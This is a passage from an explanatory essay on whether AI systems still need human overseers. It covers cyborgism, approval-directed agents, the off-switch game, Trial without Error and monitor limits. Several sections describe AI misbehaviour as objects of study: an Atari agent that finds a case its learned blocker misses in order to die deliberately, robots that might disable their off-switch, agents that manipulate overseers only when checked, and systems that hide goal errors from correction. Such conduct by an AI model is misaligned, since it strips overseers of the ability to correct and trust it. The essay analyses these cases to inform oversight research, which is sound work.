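janus claimed another benefit that doesn't depend on agents being absent. People who spend hours a day with a model get to know how it behaves, and they notice when it does something odd. janus reports writing in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers by having a model write out its reasoning, two years before most people recognised it. According to janus, cyborgs would therefore make the most powerful human overseers. That seems plausible for base models. The evidence is mostly testimony from enthusiasts, though,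 and their intuitions may transfer poorly to agents that developers have trained quite differently.

janus admitted that GPT-3 was too weak to have been massively helpful for alignment research. This is a difficulty for the whole approach, because a model strong enough to help much may not need a person at every paragraph. Dupuis and janus hoped for models that became much better at predicting text without becoming agents. Even if developers build such a model, using it will be a choice that the user can reverse by opening a different program.

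### How the plan could backfire

Dupuis and janus were frank about the risks and wrote in their conclusion that the post has failed if it leaves readers less worried about automating alignment research.

One risk was that cyborgism wouldn't work. Much of the evidence for it was anecdotal, the tools might turn out to be useless, and a commenter argued that the human part of the work would limit any speed-up.

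They also worried that their tools would turn into agents, because the easiest way to make a system more useful is often to let it do more by itself. Their example is a missile. A designer can improve its shape and aiming system but can't predict the wind, which limits its accuracy until the designer adds an onboard computer to correct its course. Letting the computer make that small decision makes the missile much more accurate, which gives the designer a reason to let it make another.

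A saved Loom session can show which branches a person with a purpose chose and which they passed over, and a developer could use that record to train a model to choose by itself. Dupuis and janus expected a strong temptation to collect such data and automate the human role. Yet the improvements janus hoped for included custom models trained on a user's interaction data. A model that learned to offer better branches would make Loom more pleasant to use but leave the user with less to do.

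They were most worried that the same tools would help the people who build more powerful AI. They considered avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use software, but expected that the more effective these barriers were, the less the tools would speed up anyone's research. If the barriers proved too weak, they were prepared to restrict access, keep parts of the work secret, or shut the project down.

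### Who is steering?

One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis agreed that this was critical, since the whole point was to build systems in which the human stays fully in control. The post had already conceded that researchers lacked a formal account of agency and might, without realising it, build a system in which the human wasn't the source of agency.

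The user's own impression isn't much help. Another commenter, who built something similar, described losing any barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. They warned about lost sleep and the model continuing whatever negative thoughts it was given. janus had designed for this closeness, but found that seeing several branches at once broke some of the immersion, because each sentence was visibly just one of many the model could have written.

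*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) offers something closer to a test, starting from meaningful human control, an existing standard for automated systems. The standard has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to an identifiable person who understands what the system can do and what their own role is.

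A person can be busy and still not meet the tracking condition. In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and gets a picture that matches the request, but the system's default style may have determined everything else about it. The user can spend an hour changing the prompt and choosing among pictures without leaving the range the system easily produces. A system that learns the user's tastes could narrow that range further by offering more pictures like the ones the user has accepted.

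Cao adapts tracking to creative work, where people often find out what they want along the way. The adapted version has four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The person can reflect on those changes and accept or reject them.
- A change in the person's reasons makes a difference to what comes next.
- The person can refuse the system's default direction and start one that it didn't offer.

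The user who supplied 40 bits might fail this test. Someone who only picks among four branches never introduces a direction that wasn't offered, though they could by typing a single sentence. Loom allows both, so one user can be in control while another is only kept busy. Users don't have to explain every choice to meet the standard. A writer who can only say that something is wrong with a paragraph may still be in control if that feeling consistently affects what they reject and revise.

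People can also invent reasons afterwards. A user who sees an impressive result may sincerely believe they intended it all along. Cao therefore asks whether the work would have developed differently without the reason. That is hard to judge from a finished text, and in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) complains more generally that final products hide how a collaboration unfolded. A Loom tree is better evidence because it includes the branches the person turned down.

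An experimenter could also give the same opening to two people with opposite aims. If they ended up with nearly the same text, the model probably controlled its direction. Another session could replace the person with dice rolls to test whether readers can tell the difference. Cao's conditions are a proposed standard and not yet a validated measurement. They also cover only authorship, so work that meets them can still be dangerous.

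In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to re-rolling dice. Users can still claim copyright in their own writing where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of AI material. A Loom user who only picked one branch would probably have a weak claim, while one who heavily edited and arranged the text might have a better one, but only to those contributions. The office judges each case separately, and its guidance doesn't bind the courts.

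### Editing instead of generating

Buterin came to a similar view outside alignment research. In August 2025 he complained on X that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible. He wrote that more paths for human input would be safer and produce better output, "now for quite a while going forward" (reproduced in CryptoRank's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*, 2025). In the same post, he said he was much more excited about open-weight models with good editing functions than about models that only create from scratch (MyToken, *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*).

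He had described the stakes more dramatically in January 2025 (the date CryptoRank gives), when he wrote that AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind". A mecha is a giant robot with a human pilot. The alternative was independent, self-replicating intelligent life, and he thought building that without the suits risked leaving humanity permanently powerless. BlockTempo reports that he saw early signs of the better path in video tools that let people adjust the result in real time instead of typing a prompt and waiting.

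If a model writes from scratch, an inattentive user ends up with the model's text, but if it edits the user's own draft, whatever it leaves alone is still the user's. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, let people build their own editing tools and keep them even if a company loses interest. But they also let anyone train the model to work without an editor.

Buterin also wished for a brain-computer interface that would show him the work as the model generated it, detect how he felt about each part, and adjust accordingly. Such a device might pick up far more than 40 bits. But if it acted on momentary displeasure before he had thought about it, he would not have the chance to decide whether the displeasure was justified, and Cao's second condition requires that chance.

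Developers have put little effort into tools of this kind. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that this isn't inevitable, and they attribute the field's bias towards automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. A developer could instead make human agency a training objective by rewarding the model for finding the steps where a person's view would change the result and asking about them.

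The form of the question would matter, because an open question needs an answer in the person's own words, while a menu with a recommended option mostly gets clicks. The training score would matter too. If it rose with the person's share of the work, the model could learn to ask a lot of pointless questions.

By April 2026 Buterin was running agents himself. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes software that lets an agent read his messages and write to him freely, but requires his approval before it writes to anyone else. For risky actions he wants both the person and the model to agree, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

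His programming went less smoothly. He wanted a piece of cryptographic code and kept trying to get the model on his laptop to fix its mistakes. He went back to writing the code by hand, then gave up and sent the problem to Claude, a much stronger model that runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude solved it on the first attempt.

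## Does a system that learns from people go on needing them?

Dupuis and janus worried that somebody would use saved Loom sessions to train a model to choose in the person's place. Some other proposals do this by design. The system learns how a person judges, then uses its own predictions of that judgement for most decisions.

### An agent that predicts approval

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a system in *Approval directed agents*. He imagined an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

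If Arthur contained a program that could answer questions in plain language, the estimate could be its answer to a single question: how would Hugh rate action *a*, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think?

Arthur usually can't be sure, so it matters how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Christiano wanted Hugh to punish a wrong crossing severely and excess caution only slightly. For example, if a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, and a detour gets 0.995 either way, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

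An agent like this, here called Arthur, does only what looks good to both him and Hugh, his human overseer. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. So why wouldn't Hugh just do the work himself? Christiano's first answer was that Hugh "just participates in a hypothetical rating process" and can oversee many Arthurs while he relaxes. The imagined Hugh can also think for much longer than the real one could, with computers and assistants to help. He can even rate tiny steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next.

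### Where the real Hugh comes in

Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that rarely consults a live person. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that has a small probability of landing heads, say 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, a person receives the background to the decision and gives an answer, possibly long afterwards. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

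A system that made a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times. By the removal test, though, none of those decisions requires a person. Even when the system consults someone, it can act before the answer arrives, and the answer serves as training data.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents counterfactual oversight as a careful form of ordinary machine learning in which people keep teaching the system after it is deployed. They label a random sample of its decisions, and it learns from the labels. The system can't tell beforehand which decisions somebody will check, so it can't behave well only on those.

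Christiano gave two reasons for keeping some chance of consulting a person. The first is that a person who steps in once a century may forget what the job is. He thought this a weak constraint, because one person could review a few decisions a day from thousands of machines in a warehouse. The second is that the predictor needs examples, though it needs fewer as it improves, since anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A predictor that could handle more extreme hypotheticals might not need a human present.

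He also sketched how consultation could shrink as predictions got better. Let *A* be Hugh's real rating of an action and *A′* the predicted one. During training the agent always receives *A′* as its reward. In a fraction *ε* of cases Hugh rates the action too, and the agent receives a correction of (*A* − *A′*)/*ε*. The average reward is then

*A′* + *ε* × (*A* − *A′*)/*ε* = *A*

If the prediction is 0.8, the real rating is 0.5 and Hugh looks at one case in 100, each correction is −30. The corrections are right on average, but such large, rare ones make learning erratic. As the predictor's errors shrink, Hugh can look at a smaller share of cases, *ε*. Christiano suggested setting *ε* near the predictor's typical error, so a predictor that was usually off by about 0.001 would need Hugh in roughly one case in a thousand.

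### Why rate actions instead of setting a goal?

The usual alternative is to give an AI a goal and let it work out how to achieve it. Somebody then has to specify which futures are good, including futures that could last for billions of years and look stranger to us than our world would to the first farmers. Rating an action is much easier. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh, the person rating the choice, only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows.

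Mistakes should also do less damage. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and prevent people from correcting it. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, he gets a half-hearted Arthur, and somebody will probably notice. Similarly, an agent with clear instructions to turn off will do so if the user would rate that more highly, even if it calculates that it could serve its users better by continuing.

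Christiano later grouped this design with two others under the name "act-based agents". One does what the user would tell it to do, and the other does what the user would prefer it to do. All three work from people's short-term preferences. Their shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano hoped that users could keep up with help from other act-based agents.

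He worried that an agent might develop goals internally while predicting Hugh, or find actions whose description alone would distort a person's judgement. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that the incentive to choose such actions exists only when somebody looks at the action, because unseen actions earn no rating. The system could therefore gain by manipulating the real Hugh only on the rare occasions when he takes part.

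### The tenth barrel

Christiano claimed that if an AI works well when a person gives it orders, a version that accurately predicts those orders should also avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, mostly agreed but expected accurate prediction to be the part that failed.

Yudkowsky gives the example of ten barrels that a person can see into but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which is full of white balls. To the person this is a ridiculous mistake, but it was a reasonable guess from the data. He called this gap "exactly the case for continuing to have humans in the loop".

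With higher stakes, a predictor might infer from thousands of ordinary decisions that Hugh approves of whatever maximises some quantity. It could then predict that he would approve of a plan that scores very well on that quantity but kills him. But Christiano thought even the vaguest understanding of people would be enough to guess that they don't approve of being killed. The dispute is about how easily a machine would detect that such a prediction was bad, or at least doubtful.

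Random checks like the coin are a good way to measure how often a predictor is wrong, but they are poor protection against a mistake that matters even if it happens only once. If the tenth barrel turns up in one decision in a million, the coin has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting that decision, and even then the system may act before anyone answers.

Yudkowsky also worried about omissions. Suppose a person would raise an important point about once in 100 rounds of instructions. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer would be right 99 times out of 100 but would never raise the point. Drawing answers at random according to their probability would restore the right frequency, though not necessarily the right moment. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that by the hundredth round the point should have become very likely. But a predictor with only partial understanding could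 still miss it, and there might be no final round, just a slow decline over a million rounds.

Yudkowsky's argument supports keeping a person involved for unusual cases. But the system can only know to ask that person if it recognises that a case is unusual, and the argument doesn't show that it will. The argument also doesn't show that some goals are impossible to predict, however much data the system has.

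### Would needing people be a handicap?

One commenter thought that fully autonomous systems could outcompete act-based agents, even perfectly safe ones, because dependence on people seemed likely to make the agents weaker in at least one important area, perhaps speed, warfare, cooperation or improving their own design.

Christiano replied that he saw why an agent that only imitates people would be at a serious disadvantage, but not why an approval-directed agent would be. Ideally, developers would produce all the necessary feedback in advance, so the system needed none while running. He wasn't sure this was possible, or even necessary, since people could probably tolerate an overhead of less than 1%.

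This is a decent answer to the objection, but it works by giving up most of the agent's dependence on people. An approval-directed agent can keep pace because it rarely waits for anyone. If it had to consult the real Hugh before each action, the commenter's worry would apply in full.

More recent writing largely takes the competitive pressure for granted. According to *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, refusing to hand decisions to AI systems becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as they get more capable. Redwood concludes that one of the main strategies for managing the risks of AI is to let AI systems do virtually all of the risk management, including making the strategic decisions.

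### What a question is worth

Christiano's coin makes a system consult people whether or not it would gain anything by doing so. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a system would have its own reason to let a person decide. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

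Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now let the robot learn more, until the good outcome has probability 0.99.

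| | Good outcome 60% likely | Good outcome 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | −2 | 9.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 6 | 9.9 |
| Gain from asking | 6 | 0.2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a person who always chooses correctly can never make the expected result worse. The gain from asking is the smaller of the benefit lost by never acting and the harm done by always acting. In the table, these are 6 and 8 at first and then 9.9 and 0.2, so the gain drops from 6 to 0.2. It falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

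Asking has no penalty in the game, but in most real settings it takes somebody's time. In the second case, if asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.2, the robot does better not to ask. The robot is still trying to do what is best for the person when it decides that the interruption isn't worth it.

The result also assumes that the person judges correctly. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 14*e* for the uncertain robot and 9.9 − 10.1*e* for the confident one. The uncertain robot should still ask somebody who is wrong 40% of the time. The confident robot does better alone if the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time, even when there is no penalty for asking. A more capable robot therefore has a reason to ask only if the person is more reliable.

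Sometimes that is how it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also modelled an adult who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, with the robot's beliefs following a bell curve. The gain from asking is then

Δ = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *σ*² measures the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value, and *μ* is its best estimate of that value. How strongly the person's choice responds to the real value is *s*, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot has no uncertainty, the first term is zero, and consulting a fallible person can only do harm.

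This conclusion has held in later work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff for designers, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it isn't useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates preferences that the robot uses to estimate what they value. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough.

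Designers could build in permanent uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty gives it more reason to wait but makes it less useful, and its value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

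### A pessimist and its mentor

The off-switch game contains a single decision. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) analysed an agent that makes decisions indefinitely, and proved how its need for help changes over time. The agent is a reinforcement learner, so it learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it either acts or defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. The mentor can be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe, so the design doesn't strictly need a human even at the start.

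The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the probability, say 95%. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives, and prefers the plan for which this value is highest. *Y* is the value for that plan.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. Call that value *X*. The agent defers if

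*X* > *Y* + *Z*

where *Z* is a random positive number. It also defers if *Y* is zero, which means that every plan looks worthless in the worst case. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If *X* is 0.9 and *Y* is 0.5, the agent asks 20% of the time. Once the difference has shrunk to 0.02, it asks 1% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns twice as much reward as tails. The mentor flips a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more often.

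The safety result still holds if the agent stops asking the mentor for help. For a very broad class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause one. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, observations can't favor the true model over this one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model under consideration, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

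The agent becomes competent by learning from the mentor and stays cautious because it is pessimistic. If someone could build such an agent, it would be a strong argument against requiring a person for safety, at least for unprecedented disasters. But nobody can run the agent as defined except with very simple sets of models. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. They also describe its behavior in the limit, without establishing when its questions will become rare.

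A related kind of learner only copies a demonstrator, and how often it needs a person is easy to calculate. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability, so it doesn't ask when the models agree. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a driver braking and 0.1 to swerving, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with 0.1, and asks with 0.3.

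### Four and a half hours of Atari

Theorems about idealised agents don't show how much human work the learning would take. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Trial without Error*, using three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn each game without ever doing anything a human overseer had declared catastrophic. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and avoid dying on the first level of Road Runner.

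The experiment had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of two of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. They blocked catastrophic actions and replaced them with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to imitate the blocking decisions. They called it the Blocker.
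3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In the paper's words, at the end of the first stage "the human retires". (Strictly, the human was a supervisor, since any action they didn't block went ahead. But a classifier that can imitate blocking could imitate approval in much the same way.)

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

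An agent that was penalized but not blocked never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent had to be monitored for as long as it kept learning, but the monitor didn't have to be a person.

The game Road Runner shows what can go wrong after the person leaves. Agents had found that dying at the right moment let them replay the first level, where they scored more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the agent then died almost as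 often as one with no oversight. Yudkowsky's tenth barrel turned up by chance, but this agent could raise its score by finding a case the Blocker missed.

People had to watch recordings to find the failure. They then spent only 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how the human hours would grow in harder settings:

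hours of oversight = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, collecting the examples took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. Examples came quickly because a beginner often tries the forbidden move. An agent that had learned to avoid it would try it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

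These figures suggest that people may still be needed after a system starts behaving well. Such a system makes few mistakes for its overseer to judge, so a replacement for the overseer has little to learn from, and people may be hardest to replace in rare cases.

Saunders and colleagues suggested reducing the hours of human oversight by using classifiers that learn from fewer examples, having agents seek out catastrophes early, and calling the human back only when the agent is about to enter unfamiliar territory. In one version of the last idea, the system blocks any action that might lead somewhere new until a person has evaluated it, so it would need human participation for as long as there were new places to go. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) continued in this direction by having the agent learn a model of its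 environment to reduce oversight time.

### Asking without doubt

In all these designs, the system needs a person only while it is uncertain, unless someone requires it to keep asking. An agent stops asking once it is confident that it knows what the person wants, whether or not it is right. Christiano therefore added a rule to his proposal that, in high-stakes settings, the person should sometimes make the agent consult them even if it correctly knows what they want, so that it also asks when it only thinks it knows.

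The off-switch example shows roughly when such a rule is worth having. Suppose asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5 and the robot is 99% confident that its plan is good. If that confidence is justified, forcing the robot to ask loses 0.3 on average. If the true probability is only 60%, forcing it to ask gains 7.5, because the robot would otherwise go ahead with a plan whose expected value is −2. The rule is therefore beneficial overall if the confidence is misplaced in this way in more than about 4% of cases. The robot can't estimate that frequency from its own confidence, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as a record of how often similar systems were wrong.

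Models may be fairly good at following an imposed rule, as they were in Pochampally's tests. But the system then keeps asking people because of a policy, and whoever wrote the policy can withdraw it, citing a long run of questions whose answers the system had already predicted. Christiano himself didn't intend actual humans to be involved permanently. He expected their involvement to last, at most, until everything people thought about AI at the time was obsolete.

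## Is there anything that only a person can supply?

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that some kinds of work would still need people even if an AI system learned to predict people's judgements so well that it almost never needed to ask for one. They give three grounds for keeping a person involved, and expect better AI to weaken only one of them.

| Ground | Example | Does it survive better AI? |
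|---|---|---|
| Complementary ability | A cook tastes a recipe that an AI devised | Only while people can do something useful that the AI can't |
| The value of taking part | A student works through a proof to learn from it | Yes, as long as people value taking part |
| Goals that form during the work | A designer changes the brief after seeing drafts | Yes |

The value of taking part includes accountability as well as learning, as when a doctor authorises a treatment because the doctor answers for it. This ground supports a policy and not a structural requirement. (The proof comes out just as well if the student sleeps through it.)

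### Different mistakes

People can improve on a more accurate AI if they make different mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by having people and an AI judge whether 1,918 chatbot-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. (The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which probably flatters these results a little.)

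Broader tests have been less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Choosing the right answer whenever either the group or the AI had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But the methods tested for choosing between the two were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than whichever was better alone.

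People still get some things right that these models get wrong, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell when. The 12.7% also comes from tasks chosen partly because models found them hard, so the share in ordinary work may be quite different. Shi and colleagues did find that a model's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with another model's, and that is a decent reason to keep people as checkers for now. Fourati and colleagues don't regard it as a decisive long-term reason. A future AI may acquire the missing ability or reach the same result another way, for instance by predicting flavour from chemistry without tasting anything.

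### A poster for the library

The third ground rests on what Fourati and colleagues call target emergence. A target is the standard for success, and it emerges when drafts, comparisons or explanations clarify or change it.

Suppose a librarian asks an AI system for a poster about the library's new evening hours. Her brief says "modern and minimal", and the system makes six drafts. They could affect her goal in three ways:

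- They could reveal it. Two drafts show stacks of books, and she realises that she never wanted books on the poster but hadn't thought to say so.
- They could refine it. "Minimal" turns into two colours, one typeface and no photographs.
- They could constitute it, which means forming or replacing the standard itself. The most elegant draft uses thin grey lettering, and she thinks of the older visitors who would struggle to read it. She now wants a poster that someone with poor eyesight can read from across the street, and she rejects a draft that did exactly what the brief asked.

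Many of her requests would leave the goal alone. "Make it brighter" changes the poster, and "show me three layouts first" changes the procedure.

There is good evidence that goals shift in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people form preferences partly by acting and choosing. For example, people often value an option more after picking it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. In a preliminary study for *DuetUI* (2025), a system in which a person and an agent build an interface together, users also worked out what they wanted as they worked. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) recommends that AI systems produce rough drafts before starting a long task, so that users can recognise what they want.

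This shows that a system working only from the first brief would sometimes make the wrong poster, but not that the person must stay involved.

### Could the AI skip the drafts?

A system that guesses better could make some drafts unnecessary. Fourati and colleagues accept that if the librarian never wanted books on the poster, a system that knew her taste could leave them out. The harder case is a system that predicts how her goal would change. Given the request "modern and minimal", it would foresee that she would end up caring about legibility and produce the legible poster straight away.

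One of their replies is that small errors add up. In their simplest model, a goal has two possible values and a 5% chance of switching in each round, for reasons that nobody can observe beforehand. The probability of predicting every round correctly is then at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059

or about 0.6% over 100 rounds. This does show that exact prediction can be impossible even when the rule is simple, which is all they use it for. But the librarian doesn't need the system to reconstruct every change of mind. In the same model, a guess at the final goal alone is right about half the time. That is no better than tossing a coin, but it is far better than 0.6%, and real people's goals are probably less random than this.

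Their better reply is that even a correct prediction might not be enough. They imagine someone who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would come to prefer a warm neighbourhood café after seeing many drafts. If the system produces the café picture immediately, the person may reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would have made it appealing.

The system could also supply a convincing explanation of why the café is better. Fourati and colleagues answer that this explanation would take the place of the drafts, so the joint work would only be shortened to "a single persuasive exchange".

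This saves the theory and keeps the person necessary, but their part may amount to reading one message and agreeing, which is the single bit that an approver supplies. The more skilful the persuasion, the less reason there is to think that the goal is the person's own. Fourati and colleagues accept that any system that helps people form goals will influence them, and they call this manipulation when the system undermines people's ability to notice, contest or redirect the influence. They also warn of "target collapse", in which a system narrows the options too early and different users end up with similar goals.

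Users may not notice when they are contributing little. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people relied heavily on AI drafts, often making only small edits, but still said they had kept control and authorship.

Without the librarian, the AI can still make a poster, possibly a better one, but not one that she has come to want. Human participation is therefore structurally necessary only if a particular person has to endorse the output, and a system that serves nobody in particular can do without it. Even then, under the theory, the librarian is needed only while her goal is still forming. Once she has settled on large black lettering, Fourati and colleagues would let the AI do the rest.

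### Two runs, one record

Somebody still has to find out whether the AI is pursuing the settled goal. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what information that takes. They define a system's internal record as every input, state, output and log that the system can read. A run has drifted if the goal the system is pursuing differs from the one people authorised.

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update service A. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a name that another program translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to A, but in another it leads to service B, so the agent updates the wrong service. The agent issues the same commands and gets the same replies both times, so the records of the two runs are identical.

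A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, because it has the same evidence. But the correct verdict is "no drift" for one run and "drift" for the other, so the monitor gets one of them wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

The proof applies to human monitors too. An experienced engineer who knows nothing beyond the log can't tell the runs apart. An approval gate has the same weakness if the reviewer sees only the agent's own account of what it is about to do.

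The judge needs reference information, which comes from outside the system's record and shows whether the system still serves its authorised goal. Here, authenticated proof of which service the alias leads to would be enough. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where reference information or a human-authorised standard enters the system. They give academic citations as another example. An invented reference can have a plausible title, authors, journal and year, and only a search of the literature shows that the paper doesn't exist. They cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

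The impossibility result applies only where two such runs can occur. A company can remove this pair of runs by having each service prove its identity and logging the proof. The result also rules out only a monitor that is always right, so one that catches most drift may still be well worth having.

Li and colleagues also prove that no general program can determine in advance whether any given system will keep its goal forever. A system could run another program and switch to a new goal if that program ever stops. A program that could always determine whether such a system would keep its goal could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Checks therefore have to continue while systems run, although a simulation can settle the question for any fixed number of steps.

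### How far apart can the checks be?

Let *p* be a lower limit on the probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it were. A stretch of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. Suppose the designer wants this guarantee to be at least *τ* before any outside check, so that

*p*ᴸ ≥ *τ*

Taking logarithms gives *L* × ln *p* ≥ ln *τ*. Since *p* is less than 1, ln *p* is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. *L* can therefore be at most ln *τ* / ln *p*, and the longest permitted stretch is that number rounded down:

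L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, the division gives about 13.5, so the longest stretch is 13 steps. The guarantee after 13 steps is 51.3%, and after 14 it would be 48.8%.

A task of 100 steps then needs eight checkpoints, including one at the end. Suppose that each checkpoint leaves correct work alone, and finds and repairs incorrect work with probability *q* = 0.99. The risk works out as follows:

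1. The work reaches a checkpoint with an error at most 48.7% of the time.
2. The checkpoint misses at most 1% of those errors, so it leaves the work incorrect with probability at most 0.487 × 0.01 = 0.00487.
3. The probability that at least one of the eight checkpoints fails is at most 1 − (1 − 0.00487)⁸ = 0.0383, or 3.83%.

The limit is 3.83% with eight checks and 0.994% with a single check at the end, but the two figures count different events. The 3.83% includes every failed checkpoint, even if a later one repairs the failure, while the 0.994% includes only work that is still wrong after the final check. Li and colleagues point out that the limits can't be used to tell which schedule is better. The single check also has to repair 99% of errors after all 100 steps, which is hard to believe if the agent deleted a database at step 20.

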